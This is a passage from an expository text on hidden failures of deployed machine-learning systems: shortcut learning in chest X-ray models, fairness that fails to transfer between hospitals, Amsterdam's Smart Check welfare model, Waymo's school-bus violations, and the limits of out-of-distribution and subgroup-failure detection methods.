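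### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* that networks could also use the hospital where the image was taken, which, unlike a chest drain, has no direct relation to the disease. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York or from both, and kept images from Indiana for testing. The table gives the AUC on images not used in training.

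| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images but no more than 0.805 at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In the pooled test, a randomly chosen positive case usually comes from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is often enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

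Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that staff place in the corner of an X-ray, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the markers would not solve the problem. Training a model on only one hospital's patients carries a similar risk. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished ward patients from emergency patients without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

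Zech and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images pooled from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Because mainly the rates changed, this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison. The equal-rate version is an example of joint balancing, with the hospital as the attribute.

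The networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. Pooling the data therefore made the internal score misleading but did not obviously make the model worse elsewhere. Labelling differences may also have affected the comparisons, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

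### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did much worse on the first dataset.

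The researchers then edited individual X-rays to see which features the networks were using. In one test, they swapped the small text markers that label the left or right side of the body between two X-rays. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient who didn't have it. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These are single examples, but they show that medically irrelevant features could change the prediction.

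DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even at new hospitals. If either feature also correlates with COVID-19 there, a model can use it and still score well. Testing at a new hospital can therefore reveal a problem, but a good score does not prove that the model has learned to recognise the disease.

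Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast could distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections might still contain other shortcuts.

### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

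Networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray far better than radiologists can, and a diagnostic model can use any of these as a shortcut. If enlarged hearts are more common in older patients, for example, the model may lower its score when a patient looks young and so miss more young patients with the disease.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often the models missed disease in different groups of patients and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

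Yang and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's group from each model's internal activity. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations of disease and group that the researchers highlight. They acknowledge that this does not prove the models used the information for diagnosis.

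Within the Boston data, the rate at which standard models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some models corrected with existing methods closed this gap with about the same overall AUC. But when recognising X-rays with no abnormality, fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same score meant a different level of risk depending on the group.

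A model's overall AUC on the other collections was usually in line with its AUC in Boston, but its fairness often was not. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. In eight, models that were fairer in Boston were clearly fairer elsewhere too, and in three the relationship was weak. In the other five it was reversed, so the fairest model in Boston would tend to be less fair than others at other hospitals.

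A model that is fair at one hospital may be unfair at another, because a change in the data can raise its error rate more for some groups than for others. One model trained on X-rays from California missed illness in men and women at almost the same rate there, so a fairness audit in California would have found no problem. In Boston, the rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

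When developers had no data from the new hospital, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on the original data. The reported p-value for this comparison is below 10⁻⁹⁰, but it appears to come from repeatedly resampling the same 42 test settings, so it greatly overstates the certainty that the result would hold at another hospital. Removing demographic information can also be a mistake when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

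### Current models and products

Foundation models learn from very large collections of data and can then be used for many tasks. Li and colleagues tested eight of them, six trained on medical images, by training only a simple final layer on each to detect a collapsed lung. The best AUC was 0.964. On small collapses with a tube, sensitivity was as high as 0.967, but without a tube no model did better than guessing. When they trained the whole network, sensitivity without a tube rose to 0.720 for one model and 0.586 for another. Large-scale pretraining did not prevent the models from relying on tubes. The experiment does not show that pretraining caused this reliance, because the final layers learned from data in which tubes predicted the diagnosis.

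Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, avoided this complication by testing six models without further training. Five did better on collapsed lungs with drains than on those without, and the sixth performed at about chance on this disease. The models' performance also differed between age groups, and generally differed less by sex and race.

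The size of the drain effect remains uncertain because the drain labels contain errors. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on one of the same models and found only a small gap (AUC 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). Like Sourget and colleagues, they had used software to label drains in images without a collapsed lung. The software reported a drain in 46% of these test images, compared with 11% in Li and colleagues' data. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the software had labelled "no drain". *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which uses the chest drain to test a correction method, kept only the images whose drain labels its software was most confident about.

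Commercial products can do much better. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested an Australian product trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981 overall, and it was not meaningfully worse on patients without drains. This is good evidence that developers can avoid the shortcut, although the no-drain group included only 65 ordinary collapses and 39 of the more dangerous kind that pushes the heart aside. Most of the team worked for the manufacturer, though it also included Oakden-Rayner. Seah and colleagues note that the test images came from the same population as the training data.

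Averages also hide weaknesses in commercial products. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four tools on 2,040 consecutive patients at Danish hospitals. Among patients without airspace disease (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the tools correctly ruled out the disease in 85% to 96% of those whose X-rays showed at most one finding, but only 27% to 69% of those whose X-rays showed four or more. Because the patients were consecutive, the result is more representative than one from hand-picked images.

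The four tools also tended to miss small lung collapses and small amounts of fluid around the lungs more often than large ones. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) evaluated one product across hospitals in two countries. The product performed well on collapsed lungs and fractures but less well on subtle findings, and its performance varied between hospitals. Small or faint abnormalities are also harder for people to detect, so these results do not imply that the products use shortcuts.

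### When labels or case mix explain a gap

A third dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined shows how labels can produce a performance gap. A model sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal with an AUC of 0.91 overall, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked just 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the model was often trained to call them normal. The researchers thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically.

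Labels can also distort comparisons between groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models missed disease more often in women, in younger, Black and Hispanic patients, and in patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. But in the NIH data, men and people over 80 fared worse. The researchers warn that labels extracted automatically from reports need careful checking.

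*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) describes a related problem, where a patient who never had a test is recorded as not having the disease. Some correct alarms then count as errors, and some missed cases count as correct answers. If this happens more often in one group, the measured gap between groups can be too large or too small.

In other cases, the groups differ in what their images show. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) studied models that look for abnormalities in breast X-rays. After adjustment for other factors, the models were more likely to miss abnormalities that involved architectural distortion, a pulling of the breast tissue that may occur without a visible lump. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Collecting more images of architectural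 distortion would probably help more than balancing the data by race.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a foundation model with board-certified radiologists. On five public image collections, the model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists' gaps. Difficult images alone are therefore unlikely to explain the model's gaps, unless the images were difficult only for the model.

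A single model can transfer well for one disease and badly for another. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) tested CheXNet, a well-known research model trained on the NIH images, on data from an outside hospital. The model did well on lung nodules and on fluid around the lungs. But when Rueckel and colleagues used it to look for collapsed lungs on the Munich X-rays, tubes strongly biased its results.

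### From a wrong answer to harm

These studies count wrong answers on stored images, but they don't show how many patients were harmed. Many of the models were research systems that played no part in the patients' care. When a hospital does use a product, the outcome also depends on what the doctor does. Suppose the software misses 55 of 100 small lung collapses, and the doctor would have seen 40 of those 55 without help. The harm then depends partly on how often the doctor misses one of those 40 because the software didn't flag it, and on how many of the patients needed treatment. The patients in a study may also differ from those in ordinary care. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) tested one product in Japan on patients lying on their backs. It included only people who had a CT scan as well as an X-ray, which probably excluded many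 milder cases.

At the Munich hospital, radiologists took an average of an hour and a half to report on an X-ray showing a collapsed lung. If software that sorts the reading queue relied on drains, it would move patients already under treatment to the front and leave untreated ones waiting longer. This is a plausible risk, but Rueckel and colleagues did not observe it.

Software may also help on balance. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025), 18 radiologists, trainee doctors and radiographers read 125 X-rays with and without a tool that had an AUC of 0.965 on its own. All six groups of readers did better with it. But the images came from one hospital and were too few to study rare combinations of features, and the readers' answers did not affect any patient's treatment. To measure harm, a hospital would have to record the software's output, what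 the doctor then did and what happened to the patient, and compare the outcomes with those of similar patients treated without the software.

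## Case reports: welfare screening and automated driving

A case report describes how one system failed in live use, including what the system received, what it decided and what people then did. It can prove that a failure affected real people, which the medical studies of stored images could not, but it can't show how common the failure is, because failures that nobody notices go unreported. It also rarely isolates a cause, because many things change at once when a system goes into use.

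Two cases have unusually full public records: a model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam, and a fleet of robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia. In both, the operator found and corrected a fault and was satisfied with the correction, but more failures then appeared.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and may pass it to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems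 in a larger share of those it investigated.

The fullest analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The journalists obtained the model and its code from the city. Privacy law prevented them from seeing the applicants' records, so they designed tests, which the city ran before sending back the totals.

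Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, not a deep network. In its basic form, such a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of "worth investigating" = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each f is a curve that anyone can plot, and some versions add terms for pairs of features. Smart Check had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The features did not include sex, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

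An official could therefore see how much an applicant's assets had added to the score, so opacity can't fully explain what went wrong. But the curves don't show how often honest applicants in each group have a combination of features that scores highly. That depends on who applies, so the city could learn it only by testing.

### The city's fairness measure and its first results

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures, in percent, for the first version of the model:

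| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58 | 53.04 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70 | 17.68 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86 | 43.88 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60 | 33.33 |

The city measured fairness by the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 29% worse than Dutch applicants on this measure and 70% worse on the false positive rate (third row).

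The two measures differ because the first includes everyone in a group and the second only those who should have been left alone. Dividing one row by the other shows that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch group therefore had fewer members whom the model could wrongly flag. This kept the group's false positive share down, even though each of those members was much more likely to be wrongly flagged. The Dutch applicants did worse on the last row, which can happen when base rates differ.

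The city tested this version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

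### Reweighting by nationality

The developers then reweighted the training data in the same direction as joint balancing would. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

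Several reviewers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age from the model, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

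Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall and still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. This would be an instance of fairness gerrymandering. Lighthouse Reports found a similar effect on full-time parents. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for them than for other applicants, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

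### The 2023 pilot

The city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both gaps were the reverse of the first model's.

Accounts differ on whether the model was more efficient. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. According to a summary of the official evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

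It is also unclear what the pilot can be compared with. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check, which left no current figures for them. According to the Pulitzer Center story, which Lighthouse Reports produced with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, a human reviewed the same applications. If the first account is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period.

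Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although the project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city went back to its caseworkers. Its own analysis found that their errors also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the bias changed direction

One known fault was the mix of cases in the training data. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and staff had labelled more than half of them "worth investigating". In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. This is label shift, and its effect on the threshold is easy to calculate if the cases within each class look the same in both settings. Let s be the model's score, and let a and b be the shares of cases worth investigating in training and in use. Then

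odds in use = [s / (1 − s)] · [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

With s = 0.56, a = 0.5 and b = 0.07, the odds are about 0.096, so an application that only just crossed the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The true figure is uncertain because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and some of those flags were mistakes. Still, the calculation supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low, and a higher one would have prevented much of the over-flagging.

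The mix of training cases explains the reversal less well. The city had tested the first model on recent applications, so the same mismatch was already present when the errors fell mainly on migrants and men.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. Its effect depends on how strongly nationality was correlated with the label in the old investigations. If that correlation was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the same weights would have been too strong and moved errors onto Dutch applicants. This explanation fits the reversal by nationality, but it fits the reversal by sex less well because the city had not tried to correct for sex.

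The labels are another possible cause, since the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A false positive in the pilot was a flag that the staff judged unnecessary, so different staff or standards could have changed the measured bias even if the model's decisions stayed the same. The pilot's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier errors, which might be a coincidence or might mean that the same habits of judgement shaped both sets of figures.

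Chance could also explain a good deal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The gap is about 22%, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, or no gap. The real counts may have been different, but they came from a sample of this size, and Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% without a margin of error. The city's description of the evidence on sex as "inconclusive" therefore seems fair. It would apply even more to small groups defined by several traits, such as migrant mothers.

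Rerunning the analysis might have separated some of these explanations, but the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same. The results are good enough to establish that a model which looked fair before launch did not stay demonstrably fair in use, but not to determine why.

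### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove around such a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The scene was unusual because the car approached from the right side of the bus. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car from there, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

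The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By early December, the Austin school district in Texas had reported 19 more violations that year. Waymo announced a recall, carried out as a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

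Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November. Further violations followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could cause a car to slow or stop for a bus and then pass it.

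These dates are strong evidence that the update did not remove the problem, but they don't show that it made the cars worse. The period after the update was longer than the part of the school year before it, and more people were looking for violations by then. The fleet may also have grown, since NHTSA estimated it at 2,000 vehicles in October 2025 and Waymo recalled 3,067 in December.

More recent figures are hard to interpret too. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin total must be out of date or cover only part of the period, because the district had already reported 19 violations before the three incidents of 2026. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation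 doesn't always lead to a citation.

### Perception, rules and procedure

An automated car can fail in several places. Learned networks detect and label objects around the car. Other software, often with rules written by engineers, predicts how those objects will move and decides what the car should do. Companies also set procedures for the people who supervise the cars. A spurious correlation or a rare feature configuration is a likely explanation for an error by the learned networks, but is much less likely to explain a bad rule or a careless supervisor.

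In the best-known fatal case involving automated driving, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. The perception system failed on an unusual combination of a person on foot, a bicycle and a place where few people cross.

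The rest of the software made the confusion more dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would continue across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. When the system detected the danger, a rule meant to prevent needless emergency stops delayed its response by one second. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone. A better classifier, better rules for handling the same confused labels, or an attentive driver might have saved her life. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists issues that include the oversight of the safety driver, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policies on testing.

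The Austin incident of 12 January 2026 seems to have resulted from a remote assistant's wrong answer rather than a failure of perception, judging by the sequence of events in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, the bus had stopped on the far side of an undivided five-lane road with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

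The human assistant made the immediate error. The software stopped correctly, then followed the assistant's wrong answer. Perception may still have contributed, because the car would presumably not have requested help if its software had recognised the signals with high confidence. The procedure was also weak, since one mistaken reply was enough to set the car moving again. To divide the blame, investigators would need to know what the assistant could see on the screen, how long the assistant had to answer, and how confidently the software had classified the lights. The NTSB's findings are preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

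Waymo says the car in Atlanta could not see the signals, so better recognition of stop arms would not have helped. A more cautious rule might have, such as treating any stopped school bus with children nearby as if its signals were on. Incidents in the same recall may therefore need different remedies, which is one reason a single software update might fix only some of them. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the incidents that occurred after the update.

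### Incidents and crash rates

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. This is the company's own figure, and its usefulness depends on whether the human drivers drove on similar roads at similar times and whether minor injuries were counted the same way for both groups.

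Even if the figure is exactly right, Waymo's cars could still have a serious weakness around school buses. A crash rate is an average over all driving, so it can hide failures in rare situations, just as overall accuracy can hide failures on a small subgroup. It also omits near misses. The car in Austin hit nobody on 12 January, so the incident didn't count towards Waymo's crash rate. A fleet could drive past every stopped school bus and keep an excellent crash record until a child stepped out in front of one of its cars.

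In January 2026, NHTSA opened *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation of a collision that injured one child. A crash rate would include this collision. Opening an investigation does not establish that the car was at fault or that a human driver would have avoided the child.

The useful measure for school buses would be violations per encounter, which requires counting the times the cars stopped correctly. If Waymo's cars had met 5,000 stopped buses and passed 25 of them, they would have failed 0.5% of the time. If they had met only 250 and passed 25, the failure rate would have been 10%. News reports give the number of violations but not the number of encounters.

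The same calculation is needed for human drivers. On 12 January, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus in Austin, four of the five while the Waymo car was waiting. One scene can't establish how often people break this law, but it shows that perfect compliance is the wrong benchmark for judging whether robotaxis are safer than the traffic they replace, though it is a reasonable one for judging whether the recall worked.

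Investigators know about the Austin incidents largely because the district can record them. The district had cameras installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News. Cameras like these don't cover most unusual scenes. If a car regularly misjudges people in wheelchairs at badly lit crossings but usually avoids hitting them, there may be no report to investigate, so a shortage of reports about a scene is weak evidence that the cars handle it well.

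It also takes a long time to measure the worst outcomes with crash statistics. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive between 250 and 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was lower. Strictly, those miles would have to come from a single version of the software. Each update that changes how the cars drive, including a fix for their behaviour around school buses, makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

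## Tests of the methods meant to find hidden failures

Crash statistics reveal a weakness only after the cars have driven for a long time. Several kinds of software are meant to find weaknesses earlier, by flagging unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, searching test data for subgroups with many errors, explaining what a model relies on, or forecasting how often a rare behaviour will occur. To test such a method, researchers usually plant a failure in a model and check whether the method finds it. They then know what the method should find, but planted failures are often larger and more clear-cut than natural ones.

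### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold, so that a person can take over. Most detectors calculate the score from the classifier they protect.

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. A classifier produces a number z_c for each class c, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

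p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all classes k. The score is the largest of the probabilities:

s(x) = max p(c | x)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.94, while logits of 1.2, 1 and 0.9 give 0.39, which is probably low enough to set off the alarm.

Another common score uses the features e(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The detector calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix V that records how much the features usually vary. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

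s(x) = −min (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The minimum is over the classes. Dividing by the usual variation makes deviations in different features comparable. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when its standard deviation is 5.

### Dogs that resemble cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence measures how clearly the model prefers one of its known classes to the others. Distance measures whether the input produces unusual features, but a network learns only the features that help with its task.

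In one demonstration, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance, however, was barely better than guessing at separating these images from photographs of dogs, with an AUC of 0.537. Cats were the only animals in the training data, so the network did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and it gave both almost the same features.

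To see how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, even the oracle could not separate the two kinds cleanly. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, but the limit applies to linear classifiers like the oracle. A more flexible classifier might do somewhat better with the same features.

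Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right directions without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

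Confidence scores can also be low for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may be unsure which one to name. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

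Suppose a detector catches 40% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector would raise about 5,000 false alarms and 40 correct ones among 100,000 images. Less than 1% of the alarms would be correct, so staff who checked every one would probably stop checking carefully.

Many of the failures described in earlier sections are even harder to catch this way. If a network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, a collapsed lung without a drain may produce much the same features as a healthy lung. The image would then look ordinary on both scores.

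### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues tested the main improvements proposed for OOD detectors. Combining confidence with distance helped on some image sets but not consistently. Detection improved slowly with larger networks and more training data. Even the oracle's AUC on a difficult set was below 0.95 with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects that looked different from the training images. This loss of accuracy is serious for a hospital, which would usually prefer a model that classifies images from a new scanner correctly to one that rejects them.

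A developer can also add a class for "anything else". Researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

Some detectors compare several trained models and treat disagreement as a warning. As the training data grows, the models agree more, even on inputs unlike anything in that data. In one experiment, adding training data made this kind of detector worse.

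Other detectors estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones, but modelling the training data better does not guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the values −2 and 2 the same probability density, although only 2 is typical of unfamiliar inputs, and it separates the two groups with an AUC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives larger values lower density and reaches 0.92.

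These experiments show that no current score works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but they don't rule out detectors with a narrower purpose. For example, a hospital that knows it will sometimes receive images of the wrong body part can collect examples and train a detector on them.

### Searching for failing subgroups

Other methods search labelled test data for subgroups on which the model makes many errors. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) addresses hidden stratification with a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary classifier, divides each class into clusters of examples with similar features, and measures accuracy in each cluster.

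The model's own features are a good place to look for hidden failures because the final layer's answer depends only on them. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. So if it is right about 90% of one subgroup and 50% of the other, their feature distributions must differ. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier it should be to separate the subgroups.

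The table compares the worst cluster found by GEORGE with the true worst subgroup, which the researchers knew from labels GEORGE did not use. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for skin lesions, where they are AUCs multiplied by 100.

| | Overall | Worst cluster | True worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| CelebA | 95.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Digits with few 8s | 98.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
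| Skin lesions | 95.7 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

The clusters clearly showed a problem in Waterbirds and CelebA but understated it, and a developer would have found it hard to tell what was wrong. In CelebA, the model did worst on blond men. One cluster contained about 88% of them, but they made up only about 14% of that cluster, so most of its faces were women's. When the researchers clustered features from a separate network trained on a much larger collection, the share of blond men rose to about 93%.

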